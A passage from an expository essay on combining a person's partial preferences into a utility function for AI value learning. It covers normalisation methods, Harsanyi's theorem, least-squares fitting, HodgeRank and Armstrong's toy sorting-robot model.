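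For this reason Armstrong wants the AI system to imagine the person in situations quite far from her present one, where some preferences are much better satisfied and others much worse. It would then look for a general formula that fits the rates, smooths out the noise and respects her meta-preferences, which matter most in extreme cases. For example, her everyday rates might imply that a vast, miserable population is better than a small, happy one, even though she holds a general principle that rules this out.

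The post doesn't explain how to tell noise from a real exception. If she gives rates of 4, 5 and 6 in three situations and 40 in a fourth, the 40 may be a slip, or that situation may involve something she cares about deeply. The plan also depends on predicting her preferences in distant situations, which is again the unsolved problem of generalisation.

### Units fixed by a shared good

With a shared good such as money, we need to ask only one question per preference. If she would pay $8 for a friend's company at the cinema and $20 for a taxi that avoids the alley, the second preference counts 2.5 times as much as the first in that comparison.

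The choice of which good to use as the common unit can decide the outcome when someone is unsure how much something matters. Suppose she gives equal weight to two views, u and v. A chicken's life is worth $10 on u and $1,000 on v, and an act is worth +$5 on u and −$50 on v.

| Unit | u | v | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | +5 | −50 | −45 | Reject |
| Chickens' lives | +0.5 | −0.05 | +0.45 | Accept |

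Switching from dollars to chickens divides u's numbers by 10 and v's by 1,000, so v loses 99% of its influence relative to u, even though neither view's judgement of the act, or of anything else, has changed.

Brian Tomasik gives a similar case in *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* (Reducing Suffering). One button spares a human temporary pain, and another spares two elephants. He supposes a 50% chance that every animal counts equally and a 50% chance that an elephant counts a quarter as much as a human. If we fix the human's value at 1, the two elephants are worth either 2 or ½, which averages 1.25, so we should help the elephants. If we fix the two elephants' value at 1, the human is worth either ½ or 2, so by the same averaging we should help the human.

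Tomasik argues that the reversal disappears if the uncertainty is purely factual. Suppose we care only about how many neurons fire in certain parts of the brain, and we know the number for humans but not for elephants. We then have a single utility function with a single unit, and the result favours the elephants by 1.25 to 1 however we set up the calculation. Moral uncertainty, by contrast, involves two utility functions with no common unit. He concludes that there is no correct multiplier, and prefers a bargaining approach to the two views.

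Holding something in her own life fixed, such as the badness of her own toothache, works well when she is unsure what a chicken feels, because she knows the toothache directly and can only estimate the chicken's experience. It doesn't help when she compares two of her own concerns, such as comfort and achievement. If achievement is equally likely to matter half as much as comfort or twice as much, whichever one she holds fixed makes the other worth 1.25 times as much on average. Most partial preferences are comparisons between a person's own concerns.

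Money can also set the unit through how much each preference would gain from an extra dollar spent on it. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggested making that gain equal for every moral theory, as an alternative to min–max. Some theories would gain almost nothing from a dollar, so dividing by that gain would inflate them enormously. The commenter therefore suggested using a broad basket of resources, such as a small share of everything the person owns. Armstrong objected that the rule depends only on small changes near the present, so two very similar utility functions could get very different weights. The commenter replied that most actual decisions are about small changes.

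The commenter then found a worse problem. If a theory has diminishing returns, cutting its budget raises what it would gain from another dollar. That lowers its weight, which could cut its budget again until nothing is left. The result is less extreme, but still bad, in a simple example. Suppose two preferences share $100, each has logarithmic returns, and the first currently gets $90. Another dollar is worth 1/90 to the first and 1/10 to the second, so the rule equalises them by multiplying the first function by 90 and the second by 10. The best division is then $90 and $10. If each had started with $50, the best division would have been $50 each. The rule keeps whatever division already exists, so a preference that has lost its share never regains it. The commenter still thought the approach sane for learning one person's values, but not for weighing moral theories.

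Effort could also serve as the common unit if she reported how many hours she would give to each preference. Armstrong has described min–max as a formal version of this idea, since it measures what she could achieve by devoting herself entirely to one goal.

### From a random policy to a random dictator

In *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, Armstrong points out that most of the statistical rules also measure a willingness to pay. He imagines a player for each utility function who can pay utility to replace one outcome with another. The player pays to take control from a nemesis who wants the exact opposite under min–max, or from a random process under mean–max. Variance normalisation doesn't fit this pattern. Answering another reader's question, one reader explained that "paying utility" means accepting something bad outside the decision to get something better within it.

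Armstrong had long preferred mean–max, but the random process it relies on is hard to define. In *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, he imagines an agent that gets option A by typing "A", option B′ by typing "B′", and nothing by typing anything else. Random typing produces the shorter string more often, but it is hard to see why A should count for more as a result. If A leads to twenty further choices and B to none, we could treat the outcomes as twenty-one equal possibilities or give B half the total weight. Worse, a random policy includes actions that no preference would recommend.

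He therefore replaces the random policy with a random dictator. Let πᵢ\* be the policy that is best for preference Uᵢ alone. The random dictator policy, π_rd, picks one preference at random and follows its best policy. Each function is then divided by the distance between its own best policy and this baseline:

Ûᵢ = Uᵢ / ( E[Uᵢ | πᵢ\*] − E[Uᵢ | π_rd] )

Here E[Uᵢ | π] is the expected value of Uᵢ under policy π. The agent maximises the average of the Ûᵢ. If the preferences have unequal weights pᵢ that add up to 1, preference i is the dictator with probability pᵢ, and the agent maximises Σ pᵢÛᵢ.

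Suppose someone wants company and quiet this evening and gives them equal weight. She can go to a party, have dinner with two friends or stay in with a book. The party is best for company and the book is best for quiet, so the random dictator picks each half the time. Company then averages 5, which is 5 below its best, and quiet averages 2, which is 2 below its best.

| Option | Company | Quiet | Company ÷ 5 | Quiet ÷ 2 | Total |
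|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party | 10 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Dinner | 7 | 3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Book | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

With two equally weighted preferences, the two favourites always tie, so any option that beats them is a compromise. A reader worried that a random dictator would never choose an option that everyone ranks second. Armstrong answered that the random dictator is used only to set the common unit. Suppose each of n preferences gives 1 to its own favourite, ½ to a shared second choice and 0 to everything else. The shared choice then totals n/2 and each favourite totals 1, so the shared choice wins whenever n is more than 2.

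Options that no preference would choose don't affect the new baseline either. Adding a house fire to a list of films changed the result under min–max, but it has no effect here. Listing an option twice also has no effect.

### Double counting and the choice of baseline

Armstrong himself objected that the method counts weights twice. Suppose company has a weight of 0.9 and quiet 0.1. The random dictator usually goes to the party, which on average leaves company 1 below its best and quiet 3.6 below. Dividing by these distances favours company, and multiplying by the weights favours it again. If we measure influence by the gap each preference puts between the party and the book, company has 81 times the influence of quiet, although its weight is only 9 times as large.

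The same thing happens if nine of ten equally weighted preferences roughly agree and one doesn't. This is a serious problem for partial preferences, because somebody who fears alleys probably also fears dark car parks, empty stations and similar places. Armstrong considered replacing each weight with its square root. With two preferences, this brings the ratio back to 9. But nine identical preferences with a weight of 0.1 each have square roots that add up to 2.85, while a single preference with a weight of 0.9 has a square root of 0.95, so the result would jump when near-identical preferences became identical and we merged them. He wasn't sure how much the double counting mattered.

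Commenters also noticed that the method rewards a strategic choice of baseline. If each party may choose which policy it submits, one could give up a little of its own utility to submit a policy that is terrible for the others. That lowers the others' baseline, which increases the number that divides their utility functions and so reduces their influence. Two parties could also collude by submitting the same policy.

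One person's preferences don't deliberately manipulate the result, but ties can have the same effect. Suppose the list also includes a three-day festival, which scores 10 for company and −16 for quiet. The party and the festival now tie on company. If the dictator for company chooses the festival, the average for quiet falls to −6, which is 10 below its best. Dividing quiet by 10 gives the party a total of 2 and dinner only 1.7, so the party wins because of how the tie was broken. Such ties should be common, because a partial preference covers only one thing. Armstrong rightly observes that a random dictator never does anything that goes against all the preferences, but it may well do something that is very bad by all but one of them.

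The formula also fails when the distance is zero, because it divides by that distance. Suppose she slightly dislikes washing up, which dinner involves and the other two original options don't. Both the party and the book satisfy this preference completely, so the random dictator does too, and the distance is zero. Armstrong treats such a preference as an absolute priority and uses the other preferences only to choose among the policies that are best for it. He expects that set to be large, but here it excludes dinner, the best compromise, because of a slight dislike.

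### Units that change with ability

A unit based on what an agent could achieve changes when her abilities change. In *Synthesising divergent preferences*, Armstrong applied min–max to an agent's best and worst policies. A commenter asked whether "best" meant the best a human could realistically do or the best anything could do. Armstrong first thought either would work, but later chose the realistic version.

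The commenter pointed out that for someone who wants as much happiness as possible, taking over the universe might be 8 billion times as good as managing one person's share of it. For someone whose preference has strongly diminishing returns, it might be only twice or a hundred times as good. Moving from the realistic standard to the unlimited one would therefore change the relative influence of the two preferences by a factor of between 80 million and 4 billion. The commenter also thought it made no sense that even the realistic standard gives different values to two people who are identical except that one is more capable.

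Armstrong replied that the rule measures how much better a preference is satisfied, counting all the consequences, if the person switches from opposing it to serving it. The difference is huge if she is about to program a powerful AI system. This explains what the rule measures but doesn't answer the objection, because a new job at an AI laboratory shouldn't change how much she prefers kindness to tidiness.

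The unit also depends on when we normalise. In Armstrong's example, one utility function will settle at 0 or 1 within a day, and after that nothing can change it by more than one ten-billionth. Another becomes 1 only if the person does the same thing every day for ten years. If we wait two days before normalising, the multiplier on the first function grows about ten billion times. Armstrong would therefore normalise once and never again. The commenter replied that we would almost certainly regret this, and that the regret suggested something was wrong with the idea. Armstrong thought that any method using differences in expected future value would have this problem, because even an idealised moment in the past has to be chosen.

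The random dictator method has this problem too. Suppose the universe is equally likely to be small or large, and total utilitarianism has 10 at stake in a small universe and 1,000 in a large one. After we divide by the average, 505, it has only 0.02 units at stake if the universe turns out to be small and 1.98 if it turns out to be large. Armstrong suggested normalising separately for each possible size, but he asked whether this could be improved, since the resulting expected values no longer match the original ones.

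### When trade-offs are missing or unreliable

| Method | What it needs to know | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Direct exchange rates | How much of one preference she would give up for another, in many situations | Her answers conflict, or she has none |
| Shared good | The value of one good to every preference | A preference hardly values the good, or another good gives a different result |
| Random policy | Every policy and its probability | Nobody can say what counts as one option |
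| Random dictator | The best policy for each preference | There are ties, near-duplicates or preferences that every dictator satisfies |
| Best and worst achievable | What she is able to do | Her abilities or circumstances change |

Exchange rates seem the best of these for one person's preferences, because they measure what she cares about and don't depend on her power or on a list of policies. But people's stated trade-offs are often unreliable. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and his colleagues asked separate groups of Americans how much they would pay to stop birds from drowning in oil ponds. They answered, on average, $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. The first answer values a bird at 4 cents, about 90 times the 0.044 cents implied by the last. Because different people answered each question, nobody contradicted herself. Some may have been paying for the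 feeling of having helped, but an AI system would still have to choose a value per bird.

Armstrong considered setting units by how intensely people approve or disapprove of concrete examples, which he thought might be more natural than min–max. He noted that this insensitivity to numbers would remain. A meta-preference for counting every bird equally could correct it, but the AI system would then be overruling her stated exchange rates, and it would need to know when she wants that.

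The way we ask people about their preferences also matters. In experiments that the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971, many people chose a bet with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, yet put a higher price on the second. A unit based on their prices would rank the two bets in the opposite order from their choices. We can avoid prices by asking people to compare a certain outcome with a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, but they find these questions hard to answer.

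*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests that some values may be incomparable. A trade-off between two such values would have no rate, and asking for one would force the person to invent a number. A vague answer can still be useful. *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2009) looks for a middle way between theories that assume exact comparisons between people and theories that allow none, and we can treat one person's preferences similarly. Suppose she will say only that a step of creepiness is worth between 2 and 10 smiles. This is enough to rank the world with 94 smiles above the world with 100, because any rate above 1 gives that result. But the world with 96 smiles is better than the world with 90 only if the rate is below 3, so her answer leaves those two unranked.

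## Combining many partial preferences by least squares

Once a person's partial preferences share a unit, the obvious way to combine them is to multiply each by its weight and add the results. The main defence of adding is a theorem John Harsanyi published in 1955 about a planner who acts for several people. Its short proof shows the assumptions we would have to accept before applying the theorem to one person's preferences.

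### Harsanyi's argument for adding

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) proves the theorem with two people sharing out fruit. We can replace the two people with a wish for company and a wish for quiet. Let c and q measure how well an evening satisfies each wish, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and let W(c, q) be the evening's overall value, with W(0, 0) = 0.

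The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the value of a gamble, both overall and for each wish, is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by probability. Second, if one gamble is at least as good as another for every wish, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for some wish, it is better overall.

Now compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives the evening (c, q) and tails gives (0, 0). In the other, heads gives (c, 0) and tails gives (0, q). Both offer an even chance of c or 0 for company, and an even chance of q or 0 for quiet. They must therefore be equally good overall, which means that

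W(c, q) = W(c, 0) + W(0, q).

For company, the evening (c, 0) is exactly as good as a gamble with probability c of (1, 0) and otherwise (0, 0). Quiet gets 0 either way. So W(c, 0) = c × W(1, 0), and the same reasoning works for quiet. If we write a for W(1, 0) and b for W(0, 1), then

W(c, q) = ac + bq,

which is a weighted sum. Nothing in the argument determines a or b, except that both are positive. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add that, because the unit of each scale is arbitrary, we can build the weights into the scales and call the result a plain sum.

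*A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (d'Aspremont and Mongin, 2008) describes further problems with the weights. If we assume only that the planner respects unanimous indifference, some weights may be zero or negative. The weights may also not be unique. For example, if two wishes always rise and fall together, only their combined weight matters. Finally, as Amartya Sen objected, the weights may depend on the utility functions we add. Min–max normalisation produces weights of this kind, since each multiplier depends on the function's range.

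*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to an AI system that acts for everyone, as in the proposal called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). It warns that any rule other than a weighted sum can lead the system to a choice that is bad for every member of the population. The minimum, used earlier in place of Armstrong's smooth minimum, is one such rule. Suppose the choice is between an evening worth 0.4 for both company and quiet and a coin toss between evenings worth (1, 0) and (0, 1). The toss gives each wish an expected value of 0.5. But the lower of the two values is 0 whichever way the coin lands, so a system that maximises the expected minimum picks the evening worth 0.4.

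For one person, that may be the right choice. Suppose a hiker lost in a desert can have a little food and a little water, or toss a coin between plenty of food with no water and plenty of water with no food. The toss may be better judged by her wish for food alone or by her wish for water alone, yet she would be foolish to take it. The unanimity assumption is plausible between people because they have separate lives, but one person's preferences all concern the same life, and satisfying one may be worthless without satisfying another. We can repair the argument by adding her wish to survive to the list, since the toss is worse by that wish. But then the theorem supports adding up preferences only when the list includes every preference about how the others combine.

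### Five preferences that do not add up

Adding also goes wrong for a more mundane reason. In *Toy model piece #5*, Armstrong considers five partial preferences, each with weight 1: A over B, A over C, B over C, B over D and B over E. Each extended preference gives ½ to the better world, −½ to the worse one and 0 to all others.

| Preference | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | ½ | −½ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
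| A over C | ½ | 0 | −½ | 0 | 0 |
| B over C | 0 | ½ | −½ | 0 | 0 |
| B over D | 0 | ½ | 0 | −½ | 0 |
| B over E | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 | −½ |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | −1 | −½ | −½ |

A and B tie, although the only preference that compares them puts A first. If we add a sixth preference, B over F, B rises to 1½ and overtakes A. B does well because the person happened to compare it with more bad options.

Armstrong points out that also asking the person to compare A with D and E may not reveal any further partial preferences. She may conclude "A over D" only by combining "A over B" with "B over D".

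The sum has the same problem with "A over C". "A over B" and "B over C" together put A and C a distance of 1 apart. Adding "A over C", which those two already imply, doubles the distance to 2.

This doesn't contradict Harsanyi's theorem, which is about preferences that rank everything. These five preferences rank everything only because we filled their gaps with zeros. The zero for C in the first row places C halfway between A and B, even though that preference has nothing to do with C. When we add the rows, we add many such invented comparisons to the few real ones.

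### Fitting the stated gaps

Armstrong's replacement uses only the comparisons that the person made. The preference "A over B", with a weight of 1, asks for A's utility to be 1 higher than B's. The five requests conflict, so he chooses the utilities that come closest to them, measured by the sum of the squared errors:

(1 − (A − B))² + (1 − (A − C))² + (1 − (B − C))² + (1 − (B − D))² + (1 − (B − E))²

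He calls this sum the energy. Each comparison is like a spring that pushes two worlds apart or pulls them together towards the stated distance. The energy stored in a spring is proportional to the square of its stretch, and the springs settle where their total energy is lowest.

Only gaps matter, so we can set B to 0. D and E each appear in one comparison, which we can satisfy exactly by setting both to −1. For A and C, the sum is lowest where its slope in each direction is zero, which gives two equations:

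2A − C = 2
2C − A = −2

The solution is A = 2/3 and C = −2/3. The next table compares the gaps from adding with those from the fit.

| Preferences | A − B, added | A − B, fitted | A − C, added | A − C, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without "A over C" | −½ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All five | 0 | 2/3 | 2 | 4/3 |
| All five and "B over F" | −½ | 2/3 | 2 | 4/3 |

"B over F" no longer raises B, because setting F to −1 satisfies it without changing any other value. Adding "A over C" now narrows the gap between A and C from 2 to 4/3. Armstrong wants this, since someone who reports a strength of only 1 for A over C prefers A less strongly than the other two comparisons suggest.

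His reasoning treats the 1 as a measured distance. If the 1 only records that the person said yes, the narrowing is an artefact. Suppose she ranks ten films and we enter all 45 comparisons at strength 1. The fit puts neighbouring films 0.2 apart and the best film 1.8 above the worst. It also leaves 27% of the sum of the squared strengths unexplained, even though her ranking contains no contradictions.

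The solution is unique within a group of linked worlds once we fix the utility of one of them, as with the least-squares procedure for a single preference in *Toy model piece #1*. If no comparison links two groups, Armstrong again sets their average utilities equal, since nothing distinguishes one group from the other.

Adding and fitting produce the same ranking if every pair has been compared and all comparisons count equally. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) shows that each option's least-squares score is then the total of its stated leads over the others, divided by the number of options. Armstrong's sum is half that total. With a win recorded as 1 and a loss as −1, the ranking matches that of the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting method. Adding therefore fails here only because the person compared some worlds more often than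 others, which will always be true of people's partial preferences.

### One number for strength and importance

With unequal weights, the weight has two jobs in Armstrong's formula. It sets the gap that a preference asks for, and it also multiplies the squared error, so that missing a strong preference costs more. For preferences that each make one comparison, the energy is

Σ wᵢ (wᵢ − (U(better) − U(worse)))²

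Armstrong acknowledges that the two could differ in other agents, but he thinks they generally coincide in humans. A person who only slightly prefers one world to another usually doesn't much mind if we get their order wrong.

Suppose two preferences both rank world A above world B, with strengths of 1 and 3. The least-squares gap between A and B is the average of the two strengths, weighted by the strengths themselves: (1 × 1 + 3 × 3)/(1 + 3) = 2.5. If the weaker preference instead ranks B above A, the gap is (3 × 3 − 1 × 1)/4 = 2.

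The second answer is 3 − 1, which seems right. The first is odd, because the formula treats the two preferences as measurements of the same quantity when they are separate reasons. Suppose someone prefers one flat to another with strength 3 because it has a garden, and then notices that it also has a better kitchen, which she prefers with strength 1. Her preference for the flat should grow to 4, but the formula reduces it from 3 to 2.5.

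The definition of a partial preference can fix this problem. A preference for a garden, other things being equal, compares flats with the same kitchen. So we should include the two flats in between, one with only the garden and one with only the better kitchen. The garden adds 3 whichever kitchen the flat has, and the better kitchen adds 1 with or without the garden. All these comparisons fit exactly if the flat with both has utility 4, the one with only the garden 3, the one with only the better kitchen 1, and the one with neither 0. Least squares therefore adds up separate reasons as long as each comparison holds everything else fixed. A system that records "she prefers this flat to that one, for the garden" as a comparison between the two actual flats will get the answer wrong.

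Using the weight twice also gives extreme reports a lot of influence. Suppose a person judges the same pair on four occasions and reports strengths of 4, 5, 6 and 40. The plain average is 13.75, but Armstrong's formula gives (16 + 25 + 36 + 1,600)/55, or about 30.5, because the largest report also gets the largest weight. Similarly, if one preference of strength 10 opposes ten preferences of strength 1, adding gives a tie, but the formula puts the option favoured by the strong preference ahead by 4.5. That may be what we want if the strong preference is a horror of torture, but it seems wrong if it is a passing craving.

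A considered judgement that two worlds are equally good has a strength of 0, so Armstrong's formula also gives it an importance of 0, and it has no effect on the result. Suppose someone prefers A to C with strength 3 and B to C with strength 1, but is quite sure that A and B are equally good. The formula puts A 2 ahead of B. If all three judgements counted equally, the gap would shrink to 2/3. I think this is a good reason to record strength and importance separately, even if stronger preferences are usually more important.

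A partial preference may also contain many comparisons. Armstrong averages the squared errors within each preference, so that a preference with a hundred comparisons doesn't count a hundred times. This favours exceptions. Suppose a general preference for company covers a hundred separate pairs of evenings, and a second preference of the same weight opposes it on just one pair, where the company would be a former husband. On that pair, the general preference counts for a hundredth as much as the exception, and the evening alone scores 0.98 higher. That result is sensible here, but it depends on the number of pairs, and so on how finely somebody has divided up the evenings. The same kind of dependence caused trouble earlier with near-copies of a world.

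### Loops

*Categorial preferences and utility functions* proves that a utility function can fit a set of stated strengths exactly if and only if the strengths add up to zero around every loop. A step counts as negative if it goes from the worse world to the better one. Armstrong's five preferences fail this test even though they contain no circle. Going from A to B to C and back to A gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The fit spreads this error evenly, missing each of the three comparisons by 1/3.

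Least squares treats a true circle the same way. The diner who prefers maple pie to cherry pie, cherry pie to chocolate mousse, and mousse to maple pie, each with a strength of 1, has a loop that adds up to 3. The fit misses each preference by 1, so all three desserts get the same utility. Three separate partial preferences can form such a circle, although a single preorder could not contain it.

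Someone who doesn't care about dessert would also have equal utilities, but their leftover energy would be 0, while the diner's is 3. An AI system that keeps only the utility function loses this information, and with it a reason to ask the diner what she really wants.

Unequal strengths can produce a stranger result. If the diner prefers mousse to maple pie with strength 2, the loop adds up to 4, and Armstrong's formula puts mousse 0.6 above cherry pie and cherry pie 0.6 above maple pie. This order reverses two of her three preferences, although reversing one would have broken the circle. Kemeny's rule, a method from voting theory, instead chooses the order that reverses the fewest comparisons. It also always ranks first any option that beats every other in a direct comparison, which the Borda count does not. But finding Kemeny's order becomes impractical when there are many options, whereas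 least squares only requires solving a set of linear equations. With three equally strong preferences in a circle, Kemeny's rule would also have to reverse one arbitrarily.

A commenter on *Categorial preferences and utility functions* asked why anyone should record strengths of preference, since people's choices reveal only what they rank highest. The reply was that strengths are often available and offer a way around Arrow's theorem, which shows that no method of combining rankings alone can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Jiang and colleagues defend their own method similarly and add that they don't insist on finding a single good ranking in every dataset.

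### Measuring how far to trust the ranking

Their method, now usually called HodgeRank, represents each option as a point and each compared pair as a line between two points. Every line has a stated gap Y and a separate importance w. The scores s are those that minimise

Σ w (sⱼ − sᵢ − Yᵢⱼ)²

summed over all the lines. This is Armstrong's problem with the weight's two jobs separated. Jiang and colleagues write mostly about many voters, but they note that the "voters" can be the criteria by which one person judges the options, and that one person with several criteria can also end up going in circles.

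They want a "certificate of reliability" as well as a ranking, so they study the part of the data that the scores can't explain. This part always splits into a local piece and a piece they call harmonic. The local piece comes from loops of three options, all compared with each other, and the harmonic piece comes from longer loops that such triangles can't fill in.

Whether a conflict is local or harmonic affects which parts of the ranking we can trust. Jiang and colleagues imagine gourmets who can't agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer the second group to the first. This conflict is mostly local, so the broad ranking is sound even though the order within each group is not. A harmonic conflict is worse because it makes the broad ranking unreliable. If a person compares six options only in a circle, preferring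 each to the next, the ranking as a whole is meaningless even though no triangle is inconsistent.

For one person's preferences, this suggests which question to ask next. Suppose she prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, each with strength 1, and has compared no other pairs. The conflict of 4 belongs to the whole circle. If we ask her about A and C, and she prefers A with strength 2, the triangle A, B, C is consistent and the whole conflict lies in the triangle A, C, D. Her answer hasn't reduced the conflict, but we now know that "D over A", "C over D" or her new answer should be rechecked. The example also shows that whether a conflict is local depends partly on which questions we have asked.

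The certificate is uninformative when the comparisons contain no loops, because every comparison then fits exactly and the leftover is zero. In Armstrong's example, "B over D" and "B over E" fitted perfectly because nothing else in the data could have contradicted them. Linking a thousand worlds takes only 999 comparisons, and those would fit perfectly even if the person had answered at random. Since people compare very few of all possible worlds, a small leftover means little unless the data contain many loops.

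Jiang and colleagues ranked six films using Netflix ratings, comparing only ratings that the same customer gave in the same month. The fit left 77% of the squared total unexplained when they used the average difference in stars, but 30% when they used only which film each customer rated higher. They also report 115% for a version based on ratios, but a least-squares fit measured with its own weights cannot exceed 100%, which is what giving every film the same score would leave. The inconsistency was greatest in two triangles containing both *Witness* and *October Sky*, and the order of those two films changed between methods. Six films are too few to settle much, but the result suggests that the strengths people report for their preferences may be less consistent than the directions.

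The same method can reconcile the exchange rates a person gives between preferences when we ask for trade-offs. Exchange rates multiply along a chain, so their logarithms add. Jiang and colleagues apply the method to seven currencies, and a single price for each currency fits the logarithms of the market rates almost perfectly. People's answers are less consistent than market rates. Suppose someone says that A is worth 2 of B, that B is worth 3 of C, and that A is worth 12 of C, when her first two answers imply 6. If the three answers count equally, fitting the logarithms multiplies the first two rates by the cube root of 2, about 1.26, and divides the third by the same amount. The adjusted rates are 2.52, 3.78 and 9.52, and the first two now multiply to give the third.

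Jiang and colleagues also consider minimising the sum of the absolute errors rather than the squared errors, which makes the result less sensitive to extreme reports. For four equally weighted reports of 4, 5, 6 and 40, any gap between 5 and 6 would then be best. This improvement depends on setting each report's importance weight separately from its strength. If strength also set importance, the best gap would be 40.

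### Strengths inferred from repeated choices

All these methods need someone to state how strong each preference is. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, infers strength from how often a person chooses one option over another. It gives each option a score s and assumes that she chooses A over B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

The gap between the scores is then the logarithm of the odds, log(P/(1 − P)). Choosing A half the time gives a gap of 0, choosing it 75% of the time gives 1.1, and choosing it 99% of the time gives 4.6. Developers usually use this formula to train reward models for language models.

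HodgeRank can take these log-odds as its stated gaps, but they measure how reliably a person chooses, which may differ from how much the choice matters to her. Offered $10 or $9, she will take the $10 almost every time, so the model puts the two sums far apart. If she picks the better of two careers only 75% of the time because they are hard to judge, the model puts them only 1.1 apart, although the choice of career matters far more to her than a dollar.

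In Armstrong's five preferences, A never loses a comparison. If we treat each preference as one observed choice, raising A's score in the Bradley–Terry model always makes the data more probable, so the best-fitting score is infinite. For every score to be finite, each option must beat every other, directly or through a chain of wins. The model therefore gives finite scores only when people sometimes contradict themselves, while least squares can give finite utilities to someone who never does.

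## A complete worked case: the sorting robot

Armstrong tried all these steps together on one imaginary agent, a sorting robot. The robot serves as the "algorithmic stand-in" for the human in a toy model that he announced in *Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited* and completed in *Full toy model for preference learning* in October 2019. He would have preferred a real machine-learning agent with overlapping and slightly contradictory models of the world, but he couldn't find one that was transparent enough.

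The robot works in a room with a conveyor belt and four bins. Red cubes and blue eggs, which Armstrong calls rubes and bleggs, appear on the belt. The belt moves them one square to the right at each time step until they leave the room for good. The robot has a thousand time steps and can carry one small object at a time. Armstrong imagines that somebody trained it sloppily, so its preferences conflict in some places and have gaps in others.

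### From answers to a first utility function

One-step hypotheticals are questions to the robot about the position of a single object, with everything else the same. The robot's answers vary with the phrasing, so each preference has a mean weight and a standard deviation. The robot cares less about eggs than about cubes, and Armstrong subtracts 3 from four of the cube weights to get the egg weights.

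| Preference | Weight for cubes | Weight for eggs |
|---|---|---|
| Right bin over wrong bin | 20 | 17 |
| Right bin over floor | 12 | 9 |
| Floor over wrong bin | 12 | 9 |
| Floor over conveyor belt | 2 | 0 |
| Each belt position over the next one to the right | 1 | 1 |

The fourth egg weight would be −1, but weights can't be negative, so the robot has no such preference about eggs. If someone asks it to compare a cube in the cube bin with a cube on the belt, it works out the answer from "bin over floor" and "floor over belt". That answer is a composite judgement in the sense of *Simple and composite partial preferences*, so it doesn't go on the list.

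At this stage, machine learning groups the different phrasings of each question, which gives the means and standard deviations. It also has to identify preferences that don't matter. For example, the robot prefers certain floor squares to others with a weight of only 0.001, so the learning algorithm should treat all floor squares as equivalent.

The weights for cubes conflict, because the two steps through the floor add up to 24 while the direct comparison between the bins gives 20. Armstrong resolves this by energy minimisation, the least-squares fit in which a weight sets both the desired gap and the cost of missing it. If the floor has utility 0, the cube bin x and the egg bin −x, the energy is

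20(20 − 2x)² + 12(12 − x)² + 12(12 − x)²

which is lowest at x = (20² + 12²)/(2 × 20 + 12) = 10.46. The same calculation for eggs gives 8.60. If C is 1 for a cube in the cube bin and −1 for a cube in the egg bin, and E is the equivalent for eggs, the utility function so far is 10.46C + 8.60E.

The fitted gaps are close to those the robot reported. For cubes, the bins are 20.9 apart (reported as 20) and each bin is 10.46 from the floor (reported as 12). For eggs, the same gaps are 17.2 (reported as 17) and 8.60 (reported as 9). Weighting every comparison equally would have changed the distances from the floor only slightly, to 10.67 for cubes and 8.67 for eggs, so using the weight twice does little harm here.

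### The egg on the belt

The belt preferences are harder to fit. A cube on the belt should be about 2 worse than a cube on the floor, and each step to the right should lower its value by 1. If both held exactly on average, the four belt positions would be worth −0.5, −1.5, −2.5 and −3.5, and a cube that left the room would be worth −4.5, compared with −4.44 in Armstrong's fit.

The robot's only preference about eggs is that each step to the right is worse than the last, so nothing links the belt to the rest of the room. The procedure applies its default for unlinked worlds and gives the belt group an average of 0. The four positions get 2, 1, 0 and −1, and leaving the room gets −2. Armstrong notes that this is odd and that common sense would suggest 0, −1, −2, −3 and −4.

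The mistake rarely affects what the robot does, because it can usually lift an egg off the belt before the end. But suppose it is holding an egg on the last time step, too far from any bin, and can put it either on the floor or at the left end of the belt. The belt is worth 2 and the floor 0, so it chooses the belt, although it never expressed that preference.

When a reader of *Toy model piece #5* questioned this default, part of the reply was that it behaves well when we later add a preference that distinguishes the groups. With the robot, however, even a very small preference changes the values a lot. If the robot preferred an egg on the floor to an egg at the left end of the belt with a weight of 0.001, the fit could satisfy that comparison exactly. The left end would fall from 2 to −0.001, and the belt would get almost the common-sense values. The result therefore depends heavily on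 whether the learning algorithm discards such a faint preference as noise.

### Meta-preferences as changes of weight

The robot also has two meta-preferences, or preferences about its own preferences. One, with weight 1, is that its preferences about cubes and eggs should mirror each other. The other, with weight 2, is that only preferences involving the bins should matter. In Armstrong's scheme, a meta-preference changes the weights of the ordinary preferences, by up to its own weight, rather than adding a term to the utility function. The procedure then repeats the fit.

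The symmetry preference moves every bin weight by 1 towards its counterpart. The cube weights fall from 20, 12 and 12 to 19, 11 and 11, and the egg weights rise from 17, 9 and 9 to 18, 10 and 10. The new fit gives 9.84C + 9.22E. A symmetry preference with a weight of 1.5 or more would have made the two sets equal.

This correction changes the robot's behaviour only when it is short of time. Suppose it can bin either five cubes or six eggs before the belt carries the rest away. Under the first utility function, the cubes are worth 52.3 and the eggs 51.6, so it bins the cubes. After the correction, the cubes are worth 49.2 and the eggs 55.3, so it bins the eggs.

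The bins-only preference has a weight of only 2, yet it removes the belt from the utility function altogether, even though the belt values run from 2 to −4.44. It can do this because those values come from just two preferences, "floor over belt" with weight 2 and "each position over the next" with weight 1. Subtracting 2 from each leaves neither with a positive weight, so the belt term disappears.

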